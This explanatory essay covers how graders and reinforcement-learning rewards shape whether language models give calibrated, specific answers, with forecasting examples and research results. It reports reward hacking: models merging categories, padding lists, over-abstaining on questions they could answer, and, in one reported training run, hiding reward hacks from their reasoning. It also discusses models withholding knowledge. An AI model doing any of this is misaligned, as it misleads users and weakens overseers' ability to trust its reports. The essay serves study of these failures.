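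Dey and colleagues found that people and their panel of model graders agreed substantially on whether a response was acceptable, with a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Human annotators agreed with one another least on finer judgments, such as which strategy a response used. The dominant-strategy rule relies on that judgment.

Older automatic measures do much worse. Yona and colleagues used BLEURT, a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare each answer with the most detailed reference answer. Fully correct answers averaged 0.83, coarse correct answers 0.28 and wrong answers 0.26, so an evaluator using BLEURT would hardly be able to tell a coarse correct answer such as "England" from the wrong town.

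Even rare mistakes by a grader can reward vagueness. Suppose a benchmark deducts one point for an incorrect answer and tells the grader to treat empty answers as abstentions, but the grader accepts one in 20 of them as correct. An empty answer then has an expected score of 0.05, compared with 0 for "I don't know" and −0.10 for the rainfall forecaster's answer of "above". If the grader instead marked the other 19 as incorrect, the expected score would be −0.90. Under this stricter rule, with a penalty of t/(1 − t), an empty answer scores better than abstaining on average only if the grader accepts it more than a share t of the time.

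## What do models learn when they are trained on these scores?

A score becomes a reward when a developer uses it to train a model, not just grade it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. The training software then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the score has a loophole, training can lead the model to raise its reward in ways the designer didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

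Suppose a model gives eight forecasts for the same season. Seven say "above" and one says "normal or above", and the grader accepts any answer that contains the outcome. If the season is wet, all eight forecasts get full marks, and if it is dry, they all get zero, so the model learns nothing. If the season is near normal, only the merged answer scores, so training makes merging more likely, and no outcome makes it less likely. In a test, one merged answer in eight would raise the expected score only from 0.45 to 0.50, and an evaluator might not notice. After enough training the model would merge every time and score 0.85, and the same process would then favour naming all three categories.

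Training can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) first rewarded a model only for correct answers, after which it never said "I don't know". They then rewarded abstaining where appropriate, but the abstention rate stayed at zero because the model never produced an abstention to reward. Similarly, a model that never merged categories would not learn to exploit the loophole, but language models do sometimes merge them.

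### A reward for accuracy and calibration

Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argued about benchmarks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence as well, and add a Brier term to the reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let a be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let q be the stated confidence. Then:

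Reward = a − (q − a)²

If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the model does best by reporting q = p, because the Brier score is proper. The Brier penalty then averages p(1 − p), so the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should also give the answer it thinks is most likely to be correct.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state zero confidence, and get a perfect score. The forecaster in the running example would expect −0.2475 for "above" and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which trained only for calibration, could lead models to do this, particularly larger ones. They predicted this from the formula and did not observe it.

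Not every proper score can replace the Brier term, either. With the logarithmic score, the penalty for uncertainty can outweigh the reward for being right, so a model less than about 65% sure would score higher by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

Even the Brier version gives very little reward for progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 1% adds 0.0001 to the expected reward, while raising it from 90% to 91% adds 0.018. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends giving correctness more weight than the Brier term. If correctness had twice the weight, going from 0 to 1% would add about 0.01.

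### It depends on the grader

The proof that RLCR encourages accuracy takes the grader's definition of "correct" as given. The table shows the rainfall forecaster's expected rewards under different definitions, assuming it reports the true chance that the grader will accept its answer.

| Reward | "Above" | "Normal or above" | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, merged answers accepted | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1 |
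| RLCR, merged answers accepted | 0.2025 | 0.7225 | 1 |
| RLCR, merged answers marked wrong | 0.2025 | 0 | 0 |

If the grader accepts merged answers, the Brier term makes the loophole worse. The advantage of answering "normal or above" instead of "above" grows from 0.40 to 0.52, because events that are easier to predict get better Brier scores.

Damani and colleagues mostly avoided this loophole by grading strictly. For factual questions they required an exact match with the reference answer, and for mathematics they used a program that checks whether two expressions are equivalent. Their results therefore show what RLCR does when merging doesn't raise the score.

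### What RLCR did in experiments

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets it hadn't trained on. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct, after grouping answers by confidence.

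| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it claimed to be certain of every answer. RLCR removed nearly all of this error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. It also did better than the other methods on unfamiliar questions, though its calibration error there was still large, at 0.21.

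The results for mathematics were less impressive. RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, but the second model also achieved 0.10 and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A version of RLCR that first trained on worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty had a calibration error of 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

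Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

### Learning to abstain too often

Other researchers have trained models with a reward for abstaining, the extreme case of merging. *TruthRL* (2025), the usual starting point, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, the same marks as AA-Omniscience. *TIAR* (2026) notes that this sets the threshold for answering at 50%.

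In practice, models trained this way can stop answering questions that they could get right. Gao and colleagues compared several rewards using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a set of questions that people had typed into Google:

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
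| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Training with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 greatly reduced errors, but the model also gave fewer correct answers than before. It didn't maximize the reward it was trained on, since it scored 23.4 points (correct answers minus wrong ones) and the model trained with KARL scored 26.0.

Early in training, when the model answers a question several times and abstains at least once, its other answers are usually all wrong. "I don't know" then scores above the average for that question, so the model learns to abstain before it has learned to answer. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". In their runs with the smallest batches of questions, the model soon abstained every time, so all its answers had the same score and it stopped learning.

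KARL makes the reward depend on whether the model can answer the question. If any answer in the group is correct, abstaining is penalized as much as a wrong answer, and if none is, abstaining earns a full point. But a lucky guess counts as a correct answer. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right has a 57% chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right, and the reward would then penalize it for admitting that it didn't know. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead sets the reward for refusing according to the question's estimated difficulty, and adjusts it during training if the model refuses too often or too rarely.

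Che and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. They tested it on 500 other questions that it could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of attempting one of these fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering, so the penalties for hard questions had taught it to refuse easy ones.

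The developer might not notice, because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops making errors. Increasing the penalty for errors may also fail to raise the confidence threshold above which the model answers. Many training programs divide each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. If a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, the division cancels out the size of the penalty. A penalty of 9 should set the threshold at 90%, but in this case it stays at 50%, the same as with a penalty of 1.

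To address this, Che and colleagues make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. They use RLCR's reward with double weight on correctness. The developer decides only after training how confident the model must be in an answer before users see it. With this method, the share of questions on which the small model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% and 94% on the same two measures.

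### Safe generalities and long lists

Longer answers give a model more ways to avoid commitment. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for the share of its claims that a search-based checker could confirm. The model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers, since it is easier to get one fact right than 50. Rewarding detail as well created another loophole. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

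Their eventual reward has three parts. If an answer makes T claims and F of them are correct, then:

Reward = F/(T + 1) + w₁ × log(1 + F) + w₂ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much detail and relevance count. The logarithm makes each additional fact add less to the score, and the judge, another language model, is meant to catch answers like the one about Leon Wildes. Across six benchmarks, the trained model's share of unsupported claims was 23.1 percentage points lower on average, and the number of correct facts it gave was 23% higher.

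A model can also learn to pad a list. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques of other models' answers. When the model was rewarded for the share of human critics' points that it also made, it wrote too many critiques. The paper then tried an F1 score, which also counts how many of the model's own points match. After long training, the model began repeating identical critiques, so the paper had the judge check for repetition. This isn't the same as answering "normal or above", but it shows a model learning to name more possibilities because the score rewards coverage.

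Preference training, where the reward comes from a model that predicts which reply people would prefer, can make replies more cautious as well as longer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of both and labels them reward hacking. The examples are individual replies, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Some questions do call for a list, such as which illnesses could explain a patient's symptoms. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) fix the list's length and require a separate confidence for each item. When only one answer can be correct, the confidences must total at most 1. The reward is the number of correct items minus the average Brier score of the confidences. The rainfall forecaster would expect a reward of 0.20 for listing one category, 0.61 for two and 0.80 for all three, so a longer list would still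 score higher if the model could choose its length. But a list of all three with confidences of 45%, 40% and 15% gives the full forecast.

In a test on medical cases, three answers from this method contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 when Puri and colleagues sampled an RLCR model three times. However, this method's first answer was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for RLCR. A user who wants only one diagnosis would be better off with the RLCR model.

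### Rewarding detail directly

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) gives merged answers partial credit during training. It lists the correct answers to each question from most to least informative, as in GRANOLA QA. A correct answer at level j earns 1/√j, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. If the question were where Obama was born, the correct hospital would earn 1, Honolulu 0.71 and the United States 0.58. A model that is certain of Honolulu should therefore name the hospital only if it is more than 85% sure of it.

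Before using this reward, Cohen and colleagues trained each model on corrections to its own answers. The corrections replaced correct but coarse answers with ones from the next more informative level, and wrong answers with "I don't know". For Llama-3.1-8B, the two stages together raised accuracy on GRANOLA QA from 61.1% to 74.8%, and informativeness from 53.4% to 64.2%. Without this training, asking the model for informative answers and allowing it to abstain gave 71.2% and 56.8%. Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from skipping hard questions, but abstaining earns no informativeness, so the model must also have answered more questions correctly, given more detailed correct answers, or both.

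The reward still has a loophole if the list of acceptable answers ends in a trivial one. Suppose the levels for rainfall are "above", "normal or above" and all three categories. The forecaster's expected rewards would be −0.10, 0.45 and 0.58, so naming all three categories is the best policy. Some of Cohen and colleagues' training questions came from GRANOLA QA, which contains a few trivial answers. The developer therefore has to remove such answers or give them no credit.

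### If the grader is sometimes fooled

These experiments show that models can learn to abstain too much, omit detail and pad lists. It is still a prediction that a model would learn to answer "normal or above" to exploit RLCR. The prediction follows from the formula if the grader is lenient. Che and colleagues limit their claims to grading by fixed rules because a language model used as a grader may give credit to hedged text.

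Under RLCR, a grader's occasional mistakes need not lead a model to give empty answers. Suppose the grader again accepts an empty answer one time in 20. A model that reports 5% confidence in that answer gets an average reward of 0.05², or 0.0025, far below the 0.2025 for "above". Empty answers earn a higher average reward only if the grader accepts them more often than the model's best specific answer is right. That could easily happen with obscure questions, where the best guess may have a 2% chance of being right.

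But the grader's error rate may not stay at one in 20 during training, because some evasions are more convincing than others and the model is rewarded for finding them. The model's stated confidence would then tend towards its chance of passing the grader instead of its chance of being right. A developer could detect this by having people regrade a sample of answers throughout training. Knowing what caused a rise in merged answers would also help, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

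### Penalizing hedged wording

If a developer deducted marks for words such as "or", "around" and "probably" to discourage hedging, the model would learn to change its wording and keep merging the categories. Suppose the grader accepts any answer that covers the outcome but deducts half a mark for using any of these words. "Normal or above" then has an expected reward of 0.35, less than the 0.45 for "above". But "not dry" means the same as "normal or above", contains none of the penalized words, and still has an expected reward of 0.85.

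A stricter penalty that also applied to "not dry" would make the model answer "above", even though it would still give "above" only a 45% chance. If the penalty applied to "probably above" as well, the user would get no warning that the model was unsure.

Google accidentally ran a similar experiment on a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning,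 the model kept mentioning them about as often as before.

The analogy with hedging is limited, because this was one small run that wasn't part of any production model, and it concerned shortcuts in private reasoning, not doubt in answers to users. But it shows that penalising what a model writes can change the writing without improving the behaviour behind it.

RLCR with a strict grader avoids this problem because it lets the model express doubt separately from its answer. The forecaster has to name one category but can add that it is only 45% sure, for an expected reward of 0.2025. Claiming to be certain of "above" would reduce that to −0.10.

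## Can a merged answer be calibrated and still be dishonest?

Calibration shows whether the outcome falls in a merged category as often as the model stated, but not whether the model could have been more specific. Suppose three models each give many forecasts of "an 85% chance of normal or above", and for each model the outcome is normal or above 85% of the time. The table shows what each model believes in one of these cases.

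| Model | Below | Normal | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Undecided | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Imprecise | 0.15 | Anything from 0 to 0.85 | What remains of the 0.85 |

The informed model assigns nearly all of the 85% to above, the wet category. The undecided model splits it equally between normal and above. The imprecise model has no definite split, perhaps because it has very little data for that place.

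An evaluator who sees only the merged forecasts can't tell the models apart by calibration or Brier score. But the divergence formula from the earlier section on choosing categories shows that the informed model leaves out about 0.71 bits, nearly six times as much as it reports, while the undecided model leaves out nothing.

### Which model misleads?

In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's judgement. Quality is the match between forecasts and what happened, and value is the benefit to people who use the forecasts. Calibration is part of quality, so a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still give forecasts that don't match their judgement.

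Whether the informed model is inconsistent depends on how much of its judgement the forecast has to convey. If only the stated probability has to match its belief, the model is consistent, because it believes 85%. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide, defines consistency more broadly, requiring the forecast to match the forecaster's "best judgement about the situation". The informed model's best judgement is that the season will be wet, and its forecast leaves that out.

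Murphy showed by example that consistency directly affects quality and value. Suppose a farmer can plant a crop that gains $1,000 in a wet season and loses $1,000 in any other. Planting is worthwhile if the chance of a wet season is above 50%. A farmer who hears "an 85% chance of normal or above" and splits it evenly between the two categories will put the chance of a wet season at 42.5% and not plant. If the informed model had reported its 83%, the farmer would have planted, for an expected gain of $660.

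The philosopher of language Paul Grice offers a different test, which depends on what the listener needs. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he proposed that people in conversation normally expect each other to follow maxims, including Quantity and Quality. Under Quantity, speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires, and no more. Under Quality, they shouldn't say what they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for. These maxims can conflict, as they do for the undecided model. It would be more informative if it said "above", but it lacks the evidence, so merging is the right choice.

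The informed model faces no such clash, so if the user wants to know which category to expect, a merged answer breaks the maxim of Quantity without excuse. Grice points out that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead. A speaker can instead opt out openly, for example by saying "I cannot say more". A model whose developer has told it not to give specific forecasts could do the same, and the user would then know that the model has more information than the merged answer gives.

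The word "or" adds to the problem because it usually suggests that the speaker doesn't know which option is true. When someone says that a box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball, listeners may infer that the speaker is unsure about each colour, and that the speaker considers each colour possible. *The Ups and Downs of Ignorance* (Degano, Marty and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, in which people compared sentences with pictures, showing that people can draw the second inference without the first. Some users may therefore take "normal or above" to mean only that both are possible, which is just about true of the informed model. Listeners don't assume that a quizmaster who says "it's in box one or box two" is ignorant, but someone who asks a model for a forecast expects it to share the information it has.

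Researchers who work on truthful AI have mostly used narrower definitions. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it believes what it says. They prefer truthfulness as a standard because an evaluator can check a statement against the world without working out what the system believes. Since perfect truthfulness is impossible, they propose that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false.

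All three models meet these standards, which cover a system's statements but not its omissions. A rule against negligent falsehoods even favours merging categories, because a broader answer is less likely to be false. TruthfulQA therefore measures informativeness separately from truthfulness.

So only the informed model misleads, and only when the user wants a finer answer and would assume from the merged one that the model can't give it. Calling the model dishonest is a stronger claim, since the word suggests an intention to mislead. A model trained with a lenient grader might merge categories out of habit, whether or not it could be more specific. The farmer loses the same $660 whether the model merges out of habit or with intent to mislead.

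### When a coarse answer is better

A coarse answer does no harm if the user needs nothing finer. A reservoir manager who only has to decide whether to prepare for a drought needs the 15% chance of a dry season, which all three models provide. Grice compared conversation to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects to be handed four, not two or six. He was less sure that giving too much information is a fault. It might only waste time, although it could also mislead listeners into thinking the extra detail had a point.

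False precision can mislead more than vagueness. *Wrong with Confidence* took 142 factual questions and removed the main thing each one referred to. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% when the questions were complete. Only 5.7% of the answers to the incomplete questions stated an assumption about who or what was meant, or mentioned that something was missing.

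Naming a tribe in reply to that question implies that the model has identified the chief the user means. "It depends on the chief" would give the user less information but wouldn't mislead them. An evaluator who penalizes every coarse answer as evasive would push models towards naming a tribe.

### A test for withheld knowledge

Evaluators of human forecasts have rarely been able to check consistency. Brooks and Doswell (1996) used Murphy's three types of goodness in a study of weather forecasts, and wrote that they could say nothing about consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' judgements. An evaluator of a language model has an advantage here, because the model can answer the same question again in a new conversation without remembering its first answer. That makes the following test possible:

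1. Ask the question in the ordinary way and record the merged answer.
2. In a new conversation, ask the same model for a probability for each category, or make it choose one.
3. Keep the cases in which the outcome fell inside the merged category.
4. Compare the model's choices in those cases with how well someone would do who knew only the base rates.

With terciles, normal and above have equal base rates, so when the season isn't dry, both the undecided model and someone who knows nothing will choose correctly between them half the time. The informed model will be right about 98% of the time (0.83/0.85). Ten independent cases are enough to distinguish the two models, because the informed model has a 98% chance of getting at least nine right, compared with 1% for the undecided model.

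The forecaster in the running example, whose probabilities are 0.40 and 0.45, would be right 53% of the time. That rate would differ from 50% by two standard errors only after more than 1,100 cases. This weakness is minor, because a forecaster with those beliefs has almost no information to withhold.

If the model gives probabilities, the evaluator can compute their logarithmic score relative to the base rates inside the merged category. In seasons that aren't dry, the informed model would average 0.84 bits and the undecided model zero. As with any score relative to base rates, a model could also do well just by following a trend that the base rates miss.

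A good result on the second question shows that the model could produce the finer answer, but not that it had already done so when it gave the merged one. The second question may have prompted more reasoning. The evaluator can reduce this problem by allowing the same amount of reasoning for both questions.

A poor result is harder to interpret, because the model may have knowledge that the second question didn't bring out, or it may have learned to do badly on that question. Evans and colleagues describe a similar danger with honesty checks. If a system gains by making a false statement but has to believe what it says, it has an incentive to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". Likewise, a model that gains by merging but loses if caught withholding knowledge has an incentive never to work out the finer answer.

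### Knowledge that plain answers leave out

Nobody seems to have run this exact test on merged answers. The nearest evidence comes from a study of what happens when a model's own knowledge conflicts with facts supplied with a question. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) gave models wrong facts alongside questions that each model could answer correctly on its own. Although the models were free to use their own knowledge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered only 8.2% of these questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B only 12.0%.

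The researchers then had each model write short notes of relevant information before answering. They collected the notes six times and counted how often each one appeared. They expected information the model had learned to appear every time and guesses to appear only sometimes. Two small trained programs estimated which notes and which possible answers to trust. With this system, the models answered 67.0% and 32.2% of the same questions correctly. The notes contributed most of the improvement in the overall score. Removing them lowered it by 21.7 points for Qwen and 14.4 for Llama, while removing the program that chose the final answer lowered it by about nine.

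In another check, Pham and Tran deleted a fact that was needed to reach the answer. The model's notes included the missing fact in 50.7% of cases. They still included it in 37.8% of the cases where the model had answered wrong when asked directly, with no facts supplied. The model therefore often had part of an answer that its direct reply didn't reveal.

But the plain answers in this study weren't like "normal or above". When the supplied facts were wrong, Qwen mostly gave wrong answers, probably by copying those facts, while Llama abstained on about two thirds of the questions it could answer on its own. The study therefore shows that a model's answer can be a poor guide to what it knows, but not how often models that say "normal or above" could have said "above". The models also wrote some false notes, so an evaluator can't treat everything a model writes on a second attempt as knowledge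 it withheld the first time.

### Can the elicited probabilities be trusted?

A model's stated probabilities depend heavily on how the evaluator asks for them. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested this on 160 items. Like a tercile forecast, each item had three possible labels, and exactly one applied. Some items were pairs of sentences, where the first might support the second, contradict it or do neither. The others were medical research questions. For each label X, the researchers asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. They also asked which label applied, as a multiple-choice question.

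Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, was compared with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. The comparison mainly used the probability Qwen assigned to "yes" or "no" as the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer.

| Check | Consistent answers would give | Jev | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three labels' probabilities, asked separately | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
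| Probability of "either X or Y", minus the separate probabilities of X and Y | 0 | −0.137 | −0.041 |
| Average gap between yes-or-no and multiple-choice probabilities for a label | 0 | 0.091 | 0.131 |

The second row matters most for merged answers. Both models gave "either X or Y" less probability than the total they gave X and Y separately. If Jev made its average errors on the running example, it would give "normal" about 0.45, "above" about 0.50 and "normal or above" about 0.81. The first two add up to 0.94 (before rounding). The difference would come from the wording of the questions, but an evaluator might conclude that the model had understated its confidence in the merged answer.

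Different ways of reading the same model's probabilities also give different results. Going by its first-token probabilities, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When it wrote its probabilities as numbers, it instead leaned toward answering "yes" to both. It used only eight different values across 960 written answers, and 70% of those answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. A model that uses so few values could hardly report 0.40 and 0.45, even if those were its beliefs.

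Li and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of question, so some of the inconsistency may reflect a general sensitivity to phrasing. Even so, their results are a good reason not to treat an elicited probability as the model's real belief, and it isn't clear that a model has a single belief.

The test for withheld knowledge doesn't require the model's answers to be consistent. If its elicited probabilities for the categories that were merged are more accurate than the base rates, the model had useful information. The evaluator should ask about all the categories in one question, so that the probabilities add up to 1, and compare them with actual outcomes instead of with the model's other answers. The result is a minimum estimate of the model's information, since another way of asking might bring out more.

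### Words of doubt

A model could also tell the user in words how much it is leaving out. "Normal or above, and I can't tell which" would be true of the undecided model but false of the informed one. But the doubt models express unprompted is a poor indicator of what they know.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, models used words of doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. This difference is real but not very useful for telling wrong answers from correct ones. The paper measured it with AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

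Incomplete questions gave the models an obvious reason for doubt, yet the models used words of doubt in 27.3% of their wrong answers to those questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The models may have expressed less doubt than usual because the researchers told them to answer "accurately and concisely". Doubt was also hard to judge. The two raters agreed only moderately at first, and fully only after they reread the definitions and rescored the answers.

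Words of doubt can be informative if a developer ties them to measured reliability. In Pham and Tran's system, a trained program estimates how likely each note is to be true, and the wording reflects that estimate. When Pham and Tran worded every note confidently instead, the overall score fell by 7.1 points for Qwen and 9.3 for Llama. Another step in the system read these notes, so the result doesn't show that people would benefit as much.

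The wording in that system isn't completely honest either. The researchers reward the program more for useful notes than for minor ones, so it overstates its confidence in useful notes and understates it in minor ones. If a note has a 50% chance of being true, the program words it as if the chance were 67% when the note is useful and 20% when it is minor. This may well produce better answers, but it is hedging in Murphy and Epstein's sense, because the stated confidence differs from the program's actual estimate.

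### When the model has no exact probabilities

For the imprecise model, "an 85% chance of normal or above" is the most exact forecast its evidence supports. To split the 85% between the two categories, it would have to invent numbers. Ideally, a scoring rule would give the model the best expected score for reporting its whole range of probabilities, just as the Brier score rewards other forecasters for reporting exact ones.

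According to *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that any rule for scoring imprecise forecasts must either fail to reward truthful reporting or let more precise forecasts score better than some imprecise ones whatever happens.

Two simple ways of applying the Brier score to a range show the difficulty. Lower scores are better, and the evaluator could use either the highest or the lowest score that any forecast in the range would get for the actual outcome.

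| Report | Below occurs | Normal occurs | Above occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range, worst score | 1.445 | 1.745 | 1.745 |
| Whole range, best score | 1.084 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Even split (0.15, 0.425, 0.425) | 1.084 | 0.534 | 0.534 |
| Informed model's beliefs (0.15, 0.02, 0.83) | 1.412 | 1.672 | 0.052 |

If the evaluator uses the worst score, an even split scores better than the whole range in every season, so the imprecise model does better by reporting exact numbers it has no basis for. If the evaluator uses the best score, the whole range scores better than the informed model's beliefs in every season, so the informed model does better by reporting the whole range instead of its beliefs.

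*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* summarizes several papers in which the philosopher Jason Konek responds to the 2012 result. In 2015 he argued that the impossibility is inherent in imprecision. In 2019 he proposed a family of scoring rules based on the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. In 2023 he used axioms to analyse the trade-off between precision and robustness.

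A weighted average of the two scores in the table shows why the choice of weight matters. This average is a simplification, not one of Konek's rules. With 80% of the weight on the best score, any model that gives "normal or above" an 85% chance has an expected score of 0.50 if it reports the whole range (lower is better). The informed model's expected score is 0.29 if it reports its real beliefs, so it no longer gains by claiming to have no view. But the undecided model's expected score is 0.62 if it reports its real beliefs, so it would score better on average by claiming to be imprecise when it isn't.

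Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson found in 2024 that calibration and proper scoring can lead to different forecasts when probabilities are imprecise, although they lead to the same ones when probabilities are exact. A model that gives imprecise probabilities may therefore get a worse score when it improves its calibration.

An evaluator can replace the range with a single set of probabilities. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) does this for a medical expert system, converting imprecise assessments into exact ones and then applying the Brier score. The paper cites a 1989 result by Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen that such a system should ignore the imprecision and use the average probability when processing a single case.

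Replacing the range with its midpoint gives the imprecise model the same forecast as the undecided one. For one season, this loses nothing the farmer could use. Over several seasons the difference between the models matters, because new data should change their forecasts by different amounts. After ten heads in a row, someone who knows that a coin is fair should still give heads a chance of 1 in 2, while someone who initially thought every possible bias equally likely should give it 11 in 12. Similarly, a few wet seasons should change the imprecise model's forecast much more than that of an undecided model with decades of data. A user who plans to rely on the forecasts for years would therefore want to know which kind of model they have.
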